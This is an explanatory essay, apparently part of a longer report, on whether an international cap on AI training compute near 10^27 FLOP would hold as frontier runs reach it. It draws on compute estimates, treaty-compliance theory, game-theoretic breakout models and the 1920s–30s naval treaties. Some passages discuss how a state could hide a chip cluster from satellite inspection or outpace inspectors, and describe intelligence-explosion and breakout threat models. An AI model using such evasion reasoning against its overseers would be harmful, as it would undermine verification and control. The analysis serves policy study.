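# Whether a high cap on AI training compute would hold once frontier training reaches it

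## What is a high compute cap, and has frontier training reached one?

A compute cap bans training any AI model with more than a stated amount of computation. Several researchers and campaign groups have proposed one as the core of an international agreement on AI. The only way developers know to build the most powerful general-purpose models is to run enormous calculations on specialised chips, and outsiders can count chips far more easily than they can judge what a finished model can do. No international cap is in force.

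Some proposals set the limit well above the compute developers were using when the proposals came out, so a government could sign without stopping any project. That would remain true only until training runs reached the limit, and the largest runs have grown several-fold a year. By late 2026, outside estimates placed one of them just short of 10^27 operations, the limit in two of the proposals. No government has yet had to choose between keeping such a cap and letting its developers exceed it, so the evidence on what it would do comes from theory, older treaties and the behaviour of AI developers and governments so far.

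### Measuring training compute

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. (FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second.) Much of the compute goes into pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to improve the prediction. Later stages refine the model's behaviour.

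Developers seldom publish the total. Outsiders estimate it in two main ways, which Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) sets out. One starts from the machines: multiply the number of chips by the length of the run in seconds, by the operations each chip can perform per second, and by the share of that capacity the run really uses. The other starts from the model. For a standard dense network,

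C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed, repeats included. A model with 100 billion parameters and a trillion tokens comes to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Many recent models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for those the estimate needs a correction.

A limit of 10^27 is a hundred times higher than one of 10^25. A comment under *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that about 120 tokens for each active parameter may be the most efficient ratio. At that ratio, a model with N active parameters reaches the larger limit when 6 × N × 120N = 10^27, which gives roughly 1.2 trillion active parameters and 140 trillion tokens. The comment names Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model known as Spud as plausibly the first models big enough to make full use of that much compute.

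The machines for such a run already exist. Nvidia's H100, a chip commonly used as a reference for comparing AI chips, performs about 10^15 operations a second. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. A training run using 40% of that capacity would reach 10^27 FLOP in about six weeks.

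A training run's compute total also depends on which work is counted. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now also use a lot of compute for other work, such as generating synthetic training data and teaching models to reason after pretraining, and existing rules often leave that compute out. The choice of what to count hardly matters for a run at a tenth of the limit, but it can determine whether a developer with a run just below the limit has broken the agreement.

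### Caps and reporting thresholds

Several laws already set training compute thresholds, but developers may exceed them if they meet the obligations that then apply, so none is a cap. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26 FLOP to identify the models whose developers have safety obligations. Heim and Koessler (2024) defend this limited use of thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that regulators should use a threshold to identify models that might be risky, examine those models more closely, and use what they find to help decide which precautions are appropriate. They also want regulators to update the threshold as the technology changes.

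A single model above a compute cap is a violation, whereas hundreds of models can cross a reporting threshold without anything having gone wrong. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Regulators who raise a reporting threshold give up some paperwork on mid-sized models, but parties that raise a cap allow the training they had agreed to forbid.

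Proposals for international agreements often include both kinds of limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and separated "strict" limits, above which training is prohibited, from "regulated" ones, above which a developer needs a licence or must accept monitoring. Four of the eight set a strict limit on training compute: *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, the essay *Keep the Future Human* by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a plan for a "pause button" by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, and a draft agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence by Aaron Scher and colleagues.

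| Proposal | Date | Prohibited above | Licence or monitoring above | Position when proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | February 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Above the frontier |
| Miotti and colleagues | April 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Above the frontier |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | June 2025 | 10^25 FLOP | none stated | Below the frontier |
| Scher and colleagues | November 2025 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Far below the frontier |

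The last column is based on how much compute the largest models were using in 2025. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) notes that leading developers had been training at around 10^25 since at least GPT-4 in March 2023. The largest run known in September 2025 stood at 5 × 10^26. A high cap is one set well above frontier training on the day of agreement, so only the two 10^27 proposals qualify, and even they were not very high. Their headroom, the distance between the largest current run and the cap, was at least a factor of two, though perhaps not much more.

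Both proposals also limit processing speed, Miotti's to 10^19 FLOP/s and Aguirre's to 10^20. If those limits apply to a whole data centre, New Carlisle already exceeds both, at about 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s. In that case, the speed limit would be a much greater burden than the limit on total compute for a government signing today.

### Why set the number high

A cap above the frontier is politically easier to adopt than one below it because it leaves existing products alone. A cap below the frontier would require people to give up models they already use and pay for, and the loss would fall mostly on the few countries whose consent matters most. A higher cap also gives the parties some time to set up inspections and learn to work together before it blocks any model they want.

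Aguirre (2025) also gives a reason of principle for a high cap. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay, he separates AI development that governments must prohibit, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, from powerful general systems that they must manage. Grey areas are acceptable in management, but for prohibitions he wants definitions "as crisp as possible" and rules that inspectors can verify in practice. He thinks compute suits prohibitions because it is easy to quantify and audit, and because large amounts of it, like enriched uranium, are scarce and hard to produce. A high cap would then prohibit only the extreme case and leave the rest to licensing, which is why both he and Miotti put a licensing line at 10^25.

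High caps are also easier to police than low ones. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot data centres down to about 10,000 H100s, which draw some 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. Below that size, a data centre starts to look like a hospital or a supermarket. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to perform 10^27 operations, but only three days to perform 10^24. Someone could therefore break a low cap in a data centre too small for satellites to spot reliably. A high cap could still be evaded, since Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a determined state could hide a cluster of up to 100,000 H100s, which could reach 10^27 operations in under ten months.

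### Where frontier training stands

The largest run known in September 2025 was Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. The same institute finds that frontier training compute for language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval from fourfold to sixfold. The time until the largest run meets a cap is then

t = ln(cap ÷ largest run) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor).

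If training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest run would reach a cap of 10^27 in ln 2 ÷ ln 5 = 0.43 years, or about five months. Fourfold growth makes it six months, and sixfold growth a little over four and a half. Even a cap ten times above the largest run would last only about 17 months at the fivefold rate, which is not long for building an international inspectorate.

On that trend, somebody should have passed 10^27 by about February 2026, but the largest public estimate was still slightly below that in October 2026. That month The New York Times published figures, based on Epoch AI's estimates, for the training of OpenAI's successive GPT models. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training* (Parekh, 2026) gives them as 18 quintillion calculations for GPT-1 in 2018 and "nearly an octillion" (10^27) for GPT-6 Astra. Info Data reports that the ratio between the two models is more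 than 50 million, which implies about 9 × 10^26 for GPT-6 Astra. The largest public estimate had thus not quite doubled in thirteen months, whereas fivefold yearly growth would have multiplied it by almost six.

It is hard to know how much weight to give this slowdown. It may be real, and a shortage of training text is one possible cause. A run of 10^28 on the recipe described earlier would need some 450 trillion tokens, while Epoch AI's estimate of all public human text, which Parekh cites, is about 300 trillion, with a wide range on either side. Developers can repeat text or generate more, but the next tenfold increase is less straightforward than the last. The slowdown may also be an effect of secrecy. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models that were stronger than any they sold, and the compute used to train those models is not public. The estimate for GPT-6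 Astra is also too imprecise to show whether the run was above or below 10^27, since an error of just over 10% would change the answer.

Anthropic's numbers look very different. On 4 December 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, many of them much less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, adds that this figure includes the training after pretraining, so it isn't low because that training was left out. A cap of 10^27 FLOP is more than ten times what such a model took to train.

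However, the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN. He guesses that the company's next large pretraining run, which he expects in January 2027, will use 1.5 × 10^27. He had earlier expected 6 × 10^27, counted in faster, lower-precision arithmetic. These are one commentator's guesses, but the change of unit matters for any treaty, because its drafters would have to decide whether a low-precision operation counts the same as a more exact one.

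Anthropic's figures may not apply to its competitors. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, although he has no access to their data. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, his colleague Kaplan (2026) expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOPs, even if it put no limit on the speed of its internal research, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports.

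A cap binds when at least one party would train a larger model without it. It would still bind a developer that preferred a large run, even if Kaplan is right that the developer could keep up with small ones. A cap can also bind before any run reaches it, because companies order chips and plan models long in advance. By this test, a cap of 10^27 would be starting to bind at the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra used about 9 × 10^26, so OpenAI could hardly train anything bigger under the cap. Anthropic could keep making most of its current models, but would reach the limit at its next large run if Nesov's guess is right. The parties to an international agreement are states, though, so the cap would bind the United States as soon as it bound one US company.

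### What could happen to the number

Once a cap binds, the parties may keep it, with their developers staying under it although they would like to use more compute. They may raise it through the agreement's own procedure (upward revision), which is lawful and need not involve a dispute. A party may renounce the cap, either by leaving the agreement lawfully, usually after a notice period (withdrawal), or by openly and rapidly exceeding the cap with chips and data centres it already has (breakout). A party may also exceed the cap in secret while claiming to comply (noncompliance). Or every party may comply while the cap loses its effect, because better algorithms get more capability from the same amount of compute.

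One of these outcomes can lead to another. A government that suspects a rival of noncompliance may first ask the other parties to raise the cap, then give notice of withdrawal if they refuse.

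## How do incentives change when the cap starts to bind?

Keeping a cap requires no restraint while training runs are still below it, so a clean record over those years is weak evidence of what governments will do once their developers want larger runs. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this argument about treaties in general in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* International lawyers had observed that states nearly always keep their agreements, with hardly any enforcement. Downs and colleagues accepted this but attributed it to the kind of agreement states choose to make. Governments seldom spend years negotiating rules they expect to break, so most treaties require only small departures from what the parties would have done anyway.

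Downs and colleagues imagine a school-board member who counts the mistakes at orchestra concerts in two districts. One district has cut rehearsals by 75%, yet its orchestras play as accurately as the other's, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that the under-rehearsed orchestras switched to easier pieces. Counting treaty violations can mislead in the same way unless you also know how hard the treaty was to keep. Downs and colleagues call this the treaty's depth of cooperation, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

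They suggest two rough ways to measure depth: against the status quo on the day of signing, or against the trend that led up to it. A cap of 10^27 FLOP signed in early 2025 would have had no depth against the status quo, but would have gained some against the trend within about a year. In most treaties, the parties choose a depth and renegotiate to change it, whereas a fixed cap on a growing activity gets deeper every year without being amended. Penalties that were strong enough at signing may therefore be too weak later.

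History gives this argument some support. SALT I, the American-Soviet arms agreement of 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels, and SALT II left room for nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70%. When governments did make rules stricter, they usually strengthened enforcement too. Members of the GATT, the postwar trade agreement, used its sanctions only once. Its successor, the World Trade Organization, required deeper cuts in trade barriers and lets retaliation go ahead unless members unanimously reject it. Tankers discharged oil at several times the legal limit from 1954 to 1978. Compliance with a later rule requiring special ballast tanks was almost perfect, because ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day.

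Downs and colleagues admit that nobody can observe the treaties that states decided not to attempt. They also list nuclear agreements from the end of the Cold War that made large cuts with little enforcement, although the Soviet collapse makes it hard to know what either side would have built without the agreements.

### The case for expecting compliance

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two of the lawyers they were answering, think that states have a general propensity to comply, though they concede in *On Compliance* (1993) that no statistics could prove it. In their view, officials have too little time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every treaty each year. Once a rule is in force, ministries follow it by routine, and anyone who proposes an outright violation has a lot of persuading to do. Governments also negotiate treaties to suit their interests, often over many years.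 States give weight to legal obligation itself, too. The United States would have made some military or political countermove if the Soviet Union had built a national missile defence with no treaty against it, but building one in breach of the 1972 treaty would have brought a hostile reaction across the board.

The years before a compute cap binds could help to produce later compliance, even though compliance during those years doesn't predict it. By then, inspectors would know the data centres, national laws would be in place, and companies would have planned around the limit. Officials who had helped to write the rules would find a violation personally embarrassing, as many trade officials did in the first decade of the GATT.

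But Chayes and Chayes do not claim that this is always enough. They acknowledge that governments sometimes violate treaties deliberately, especially when the circumstances behind the original bargain have changed significantly, as they would when frontier training reaches a high cap. They also consider a treaty acceptable if overall compliance is good enough, even with some lapses. That standard suits pollution limits better than a compute cap, which a single large run could defeat. Compliance also does not guarantee that a limit works. Members of the international whaling convention kept to its quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

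Their examples also suggest what governments would try before an open breach. When the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence, it set up a legal unit in the Defense Department to check each test against the treaty. The unit applied its rules conscientiously, but the rules were classified and no Soviet lawyer had approved them. The Soviet Union had earlier built radars up to 400 kilometres from its border, although the treaty allowed them only on the periphery of its territory. The United States did not react, and the Soviets built the next one about 700 kilometres from the border. A binding compute cap has similar ambiguities. Lawyers could argue over whether compute used to generate synthetic data counts towards the cap, or whether two runs that build on the same model count as one.

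### How patience can hold a cap in place

Xinyuan Dai, a political scientist, observes that one simple model, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, has shaped most work on international institutions since the mid-1980s. Each side gains by cheating once, but both do worse if everyone cheats. The model gives a precise condition for when a cap can hold despite the temptation to exceed it.

Suppose two states decide in every period whether to stay under the cap. If both comply, each gets a benefit c per period. A state that exceeds the cap gets b once, before the other can respond. The agreement then collapses permanently, both states race, and each gets p per period, where p is less than c. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state puts on the next period relative to the present one.

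A state that always complies gets c now, δc in the next period, δ²c in the one after, and so on. The total is

c ÷ (1 − δ).

A state that breaks out gets b now and p in every later period:

b + δp ÷ (1 − δ).

Compliance pays if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (b − c) ÷ (b − p).

With c fixed at 3 and p at 1, only b varies. The last two columns give the totals for a state with a weight of 0.6.

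| State of the cap | b | Weight needed | Total from complying | Total from breaking out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headroom | 3 | 0 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Binding | 5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Binding hard | 9 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 10.5 |

Under headroom, b equals c, because a state gains nothing from being allowed to exceed a limit it wasn't going to reach. Even a government that cared nothing for the future would comply. As the cap binds harder, the state in the table keeps complying until b passes 6, and then breaks out. Until then, its record is identical to that of a state with a weight of 0.9. This illustrates the shallow-agreement argument numerically, since neither state's behavior under headroom reveals its weight.

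The payoffs are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones, but the pattern does not depend on the values chosen. In a tariff example with a weight of 0.95, Downs and colleagues found that the threat of two periods of retaliation was enough to support a treaty cutting tariffs by 5%. Even the threat of permanent retaliation could not support a cut deeper than about 37%.

Incentives also depend on how fast the other side can respond. A "period" in this model is the time a state can benefit from a breakout before anyone reacts, so quick detection shortens it and gives the consequences more weight in the state's decision. For a compute cap, the useful comparison is between response time and the length of a training run. A single existing data centre could perform 10^27 operations in about six weeks, so inspectors who came twice a year might arrive after the model was finished.

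Doubts about the agreement's survival weaken it further. Say that each state expects the deal to collapse for some unrelated reason, such as a change of government, with probability r before the next period. The condition then becomes

δ(1 − r) ≥ (b − c) ÷ (b − p).

A state with a weight of 0.9 would still comply at b = 5 if it estimated the risk of collapse at up to 44% per period. At b = 9, it would comply only if its estimate were no higher than about 17%. Pessimism that was harmless while the cap bound loosely can therefore make the agreement collapse once the stakes rise, even if no one's intentions change.

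A known end date would make breaking out even more tempting. If both governments were certain that the deal would end in 2030, both would be tempted to break out just before then, because they would lose nothing in 2030 by having done so. Each would foresee this and move earlier, and the same reasoning would repeat back to the day the cap starts to bind, when breaking out brings no gain. Real governments are never so certain, which weakens the effect, but the logic suggests that trouble could begin well before the cap binds hard.

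### When a breakout could win for good

All of this assumes that a state that breaks the agreement suffers afterwards. That fits tariffs, where the injured country can always retaliate, but it may not fit AI. If one run above the cap produced a system that could take over AI research and leave every rival permanently behind, the winner would get some amount w, larger than p, in every later period.

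If w is at least as large as c, and breaking out also brings a gain in the first period, compliance is never the better choice, however much a government values the future. With b = 5 and w = 3, the formula gives a required weight of exactly 1, which no state has. With a higher w, it has no solution. Greater patience then makes breaking out more attractive, because a government that cares more about the future has more reason to want control of it.

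A state might be tempted to break out even if it weren't sure of winning. Suppose winning is worth 10 per period and failure leads to the usual race, worth 1. A state that wins with probability q can then expect 1 + 9q per period after breaking out. At a 10% chance of winning, that is 1.9, and the weight on the future needed to sustain the cap when b = 5 rises from 0.5 to about 0.65. At roughly 22%, the expected payoff after a breakout matches the payoff under the cap, so the threat of collapse no longer deters anyone.

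The incentive to exceed the cap depends largely on how much advantage a run just over it would bring, which at first is probably not much. A model trained with twice the compute of GPT-6 Astra would exceed the cap but would be unlikely to end the competition between states. A state's chance of winning outright would grow with the size of the run it could manage before others reacted, which depends on how many chips it has.

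The simple model leaves out what happens to the other state in the period when one breaks out. A government that expects to lose permanently if its rival breaks out first may break out preemptively, even if it would much rather both stayed under the cap.

### When both sides want a higher number

Patience, inspections and threats all help deter one party from exceeding the cap while the other keeps to it, but they don't prevent the parties from agreeing to raise it.

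Suppose the same two states each get 3 per period under a cap of 10^27. If each would get 4 under a cap of 10^28, they will raise it however patient they are, and patient states have more to gain from the change. If each would get only 2 under a higher cap, because both think that larger models are dangerous or that a renewed race would be ruinous, neither will propose a joint increase, even though each might be tempted to break out alone. The parties will therefore agree to keep the cap where it is only as long as they believe that raising it together would harm them. Several years of training just below the limit without a disaster could weaken that belief, whether or not it was true, and an alarming accident could strengthen it.

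Economists call an agreement renegotiation-proof if its parties never reach a point where they would all rather switch to another available plan. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) helped develop the idea. A compute cap fails this test as soon as every party prefers a higher cap. The people who would bear the risks of larger models may object, but they take part in the negotiations only through their governments.

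The same idea casts doubt on the threat that enforces the cap. In the earlier model, a breakout leaves both states racing forever at 1 each, although both could get 3 by restoring the agreement, so they have a strong reason to negotiate. But if everyone expects them to restore it after one bad period, a state considering a breakout only has to weigh its immediate gain against one period of losses. Compliance then pays if δ is at least (b − c) ÷ (c − p). At b = 5 this threshold is 1, so the cap fails, whereas under permanent punishment a δ of 0.5 was enough.

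Farrell and Maskin's solution is a punishment that the injured side would be happy to continue. A state that had exceeded the cap might have to stay far below it for several years while the others trained right up to it. The others would then have little reason to end the penalty early. But the offender would accept the penalty only if it still needed the agreement, which it wouldn't after a completely successful breakout.

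It is also unclear where an increase would stop. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people who have to coordinate settle on points that stand out to everyone, now called focal points. In his example of poison gas in war, both sides can recognise a rule of "no gas" without discussion, while "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and under what circumstances. Similarly, he argued that a negotiator who comes down from 60% to 50% can plausibly stop there, but one who comes down to 49% looks as if he will keep sliding.

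A cap of 10^27 FLOP is a focal point only because it is a round number that people have written into proposals. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP is not known to differ in kind from one trained with 0.9 × 10^27. If the parties raised the limit to 2 × 10^27 to accommodate one company's next model, they would struggle to explain why the next company should not get 3 × 10^27. The next power of ten would be a more natural place to stop, but at the earlier rate of growth, training would reach it in less than a year and a half, and the parties would then have a precedent for raising the cap tenfold.

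Schelling's argument is strongest when the two sides cannot talk. Treaty partners can talk and write down any number they like, but they may be unable to agree on a new one later. Chayes and Chayes point out that formal amendments usually need the same ratification as the original treaty, so a dissatisfied party can block them. Lawyers therefore often give a committee the power to interpret the text, or put technical matters in an annex that the parties can change by vote. Raising the cap would be easy if it were in such an annex, but if it were in the main text, one determined government could block an increase, at the risk that a frustrated party would leave.

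### Who would press for an increase, and who would resist

The leading country reaches the cap first, and others can gain on it every month it stays there. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. A government that took this view would see a binding cap as ending its chance to do so.

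A country that is behind benefits from the cap, at least for a while, because the cap holds back only its rival. That could change once it catches up. If it could build chips and power plants faster than the former leader, it would have good reason to expect to pull ahead under a higher cap, and might push for one. The former leader might then prefer to keep the cap where it is.

Much of the pressure against the cap would come from companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts industry's share of AI supercomputing at 80% in 2025, up from 40% in 2019, so a government that enforced a cap would be restraining private firms more than its own laboratories. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a 200-megawatt AI training campus costs about $8.2 billion. Five of the largest builders were on course to spend more than $800 billion in 2026, exceeding their operating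 cash flow for the first time. They have turned to leases, private credit and project debt to cover the difference, so banks, property funds and private lenders now share the risk that the equipment loses its value. The companies and their financiers would all have a reason to oppose a rule that made the largest training sites less useful.

A cap on training would not ruin them, though, because the same chips could still run finished models for customers or train many smaller ones. Epoch AI has estimated that the five AI developers with the most computing power probably had access to less than half of the world's total. The rest served cloud customers, recommendation systems and other uses that a cap on the largest runs would barely affect. Firms that had built for one enormous run and had no other customer willing to pay as much would lose the most.

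Such losses can still matter more in politics than a larger benefit spread thinly across many people. The political science blog Duck of Minerva (2013) describes a model by Stephen Chaudoin in which an international body publicises the advantages of cooperation and domestic groups then fight over policy. Those who would lose seldom give in, and the publicity may lead them to fight harder. An inspectorate that announced the cap was about to bind might therefore mobilise the companies against it before anyone else responded.

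Downs and colleagues see a similar pressure on the penalties. In trade, political leaders know that an industry will sometimes offer them more for protection than they would lose with voters by granting it, but they can't predict when. They therefore agree on penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let them cheat when the political gain is large. Governments that drew up a compute cap while training was still well below it could easily do the same, since each would suspect that its own developers might one day need an exception.

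Armed forces might oppose the cap or support it. They would not want a rival to have a better model, and a binding cap would make them worry about secret training runs. But Chayes and Chayes recall that Pentagon witnesses repeatedly defended arms control treaties with the Soviet Union because the treaties gave military planners some predictability. A general who expected the other side to gain more from larger models might well prefer to keep the cap.

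Governments and voters who fear what larger models could do would be the first to resist raising the cap. Some developers could join them. A firm that could stay at the frontier with much smaller runs, as Kaplan of Anthropic thinks possible, would lose little under the cap while it constrained less efficient competitors. Campaigners against the industry are less certain allies. The Climate and Community Institute dismisses the urgency of the AI race as hype manufactured by the industry, and objects to the industry's tax breaks and data centres. It would have little reason to support an increase, but a cap on training runs would not by itself stop data centre construction, so it would not address many of the group's complaints.

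### Chips that build up under a cap

If developers keep buying chips while the cap prevents larger runs, the gap between the largest legal run and the largest possible one grows. With ten times as many chips, the data centre that could reach 10^27 FLOP in six weeks could do so in about four days, or reach 10^28 FLOP in the original six weeks. In the model, the extra chips raise both b and the chance that a breakout wins outright, and they leave other countries less time to notice.

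A government that decided to break out could take over chips from many firms, so the relevant stock is larger than any one company's. To estimate how large a national AI project might become, Epoch AI imagined the United States consolidating most of its Nvidia hardware. It valued the American hardware suitable for AI training at about $99 billion at the time, and expected another $230 billion a year on average. The sites are far apart and the links between them are slow, so not all of this hardware could be used for one run, but a breakout could still start with much more than the biggest run on record used.

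Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, sets out this danger most fully in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a criticism of another proposal. AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, recommends Plan A, a deal in which the United States and China hold back AI software while they keep building data centres. Davidson compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood.

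His figures come from the plan's own supplements, in which computing power grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and about a hundredfold again by 2040. The planners estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, about five times faster. A hundredfold increase would therefore make an explosion 25 times faster (5 × 5) in 2033 than in 2030, and by 2040 it would be about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and perhaps a day in 2040.

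He expects unused software to pile up as well. Under Plan A, companies publish new algorithms and an international body decides which ones are too dangerous to use, so a state that broke the deal could adopt all the forbidden ones at once. More companies and countries would also be able to break the deal as they acquired enough chips. Each would have to worry that another might break it first, which would give it a reason to act sooner.

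The estimate of speed is the least certain part of this objection. More chips do not shorten every step in research. If an experiment takes a week, any experiment that depends on its result has to wait, however many chips are available. A 600-fold acceleration would require nearly all such delays to disappear. But even a fivefold acceleration would be a serious problem for inspectors who needed months to confirm a violation.

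Davidson also says his objection matters little to someone who already thinks an uncontrolled intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone, because they have little to lose if it happens faster. It matters more to someone who thinks a chip shortage would otherwise prevent such an explosion and who puts the risk of extinction at 10%, because the build-up could create the danger the deal was meant to avoid.

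Plan A's answer is mutually assured compute destruction, as Mowshowitz notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, each within reach of the other's forces. The chips would also stop working unless the rival country kept sending encrypted permission. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the computing power added since the agreement would be gone if the deal broke down. A state that broke the deal would then have far fewer chips to race with.

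Davidson doubts that the countries could detect a violation and destroy the chips within days, and doubts even more that they would choose to. Nuclear deterrence works because each side holds back for fear of retaliation. Here the same fear would lead each side to spare the other's data centres, because attacking them would mean losing its own. If the United States broke the deal in 2040, China could destroy both countries' new data centres, or keep its own and race. Under Plan A, China would by then have more than half as much computing power as the United States. If the new data centres were destroyed, each country would be left with the reserves it had kept since before the deal, and China would have only a tenth as much computing power as the United States. Carrying out the threat would immediately hurt the economy and leave China further behind.

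This is a severe form of the renegotiation problem, because the side that has to inflict the punishment would be better off if it didn't. Davidson suggests programming reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, so that the decision is no longer up to people. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm would then trigger an attack on most of the world's AI industry.

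A better argument for letting chips accumulate is that more computing power may allow developers to make AI more capable with methods that people can follow, such as large models that write out their reasoning in ordinary language. If chips are scarce, developers have to find cleverer designs, which may be harder to understand and, unlike data centres, can leak to secret projects. Davidson accepts much of this argument but still leans towards halting the growth in chips first and letting software advance slowly, because a government can always add chips later if that turns out to be safer, whereas it would be very hard to persuade people to destroy data centres they have already paid for.

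## Why did Japan renounce the naval treaties in 1934?

Two treaties limited the size of the world's largest navies between 1922 and 1936. Japan ended that system by lawfully withdrawing with two years' notice. At the time, a richer rival had started building more warships, and powerful Japanese officers saw the limits as an insult. Japan's reasons are useful evidence on why a state might leave a compute cap.

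### The limits of 1922 and 1930

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning more battleships, although their economies were weak and many of their voters wanted disarmament. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that they stop building, scrap ships he named, and keep their fleets in a fixed ratio. The three countries, with France and Italy, signed a treaty on 6 February 1922.

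The Washington Naval Treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limited each country's total tonnage of capital ships, which in practice meant battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy could each have 175,000. The limits on total American, British and Japanese aircraft carrier tonnage followed the same 5:5:3 ratio. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions no country could start a new one for ten years.

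Japan's naval planners had wanted 70% of the American total. They expected one great battle in the western Pacific to decide a war, and estimated that an attacking fleet would need about one and a half times the defender's strength to win it. A 70% ratio would keep the Americans below that threshold, at 1.43 times Japan's tonnage, while 60% would put them above it, at 1.67 times. Japan accepted 60% in exchange for a ban on new fortifications and naval bases on most of the Pacific islands that the three powers held. The historian Roger Dingman explains in a 2010 article for the U.S. Naval Institute that the ban improved Japan's odds, because an American fleet would arrive without forward bases to resupply it.

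The London Treaty of 22 April 1930 set the first limits on total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It allowed the United States 526,200 tons of these ships and Japan 367,050, or 69.75% of the American total. Japan could have as much submarine tonnage as the United States but only about 60% as much in heavy cruisers, which admirals on both sides thought essential in battle. To soften this, the Americans agreed to finish some of their heavy cruisers late. Japan would have 72.2% of the American heavy-cruiser tonnage in 1935, falling towards 60% by 1938. The treaty also provided for another conference in 1935, so Japan would be negotiating just as its position was about to get worse.

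### The split in the Japanese navy

Admiral Tomosaburo Kato, who led Japan's delegation in Washington, supported the treaty and soon became prime minister, but he died in 1923. Kanji Kato, an unrelated admiral who had responded to the 60% ratio by swearing that "war with America starts today!", came to lead the opposition. Asada (1993), in *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, uses Japanese naval records to trace the quarrel through the 1920s. The Navy Ministry's leaders defended the limits, while most of the resistance came from the Naval General Staff, whose officers planned for war.

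By 1930 Kanji Kato was chief of that staff. In March he told the prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, that Japan could not accept the London terms, according to a Tokyo newspaper report in U.S. State Department records. He objected to the 60% ratio in heavy cruisers and to a rule that would keep Japan from building new submarines before 1936. Hamaguchi thought refusing would start an arms race Japan could not win. He went to the emperor, who told him to make every effort to conclude a treaty, and Kato had to give way. The news caused a fistfight inside the Japanese delegation in London.

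The opponents then moved the argument from tonnage to the constitution. According to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, the navy claimed that the government had violated the emperor's right of supreme command over the armed forces by signing. Hamaguchi won ratification anyway, partly by promising the navy more money. Six weeks later a gunman shot him, and he died of the wound months later.

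Kanji Kato's side lost the vote but gained control of the navy. Christopher Hall's *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (1982) describes how the navy forced the senior officers who had backed the treaty into early retirement during 1933. New regulations also gave the chief of the naval staff full responsibility for the size of the fleet, so the cabinet could no longer overrule him. By the time Japan had to decide whether to stay in the treaties, most of the people who wanted to stay no longer had a say in the decision.

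### From 70% to a common upper limit

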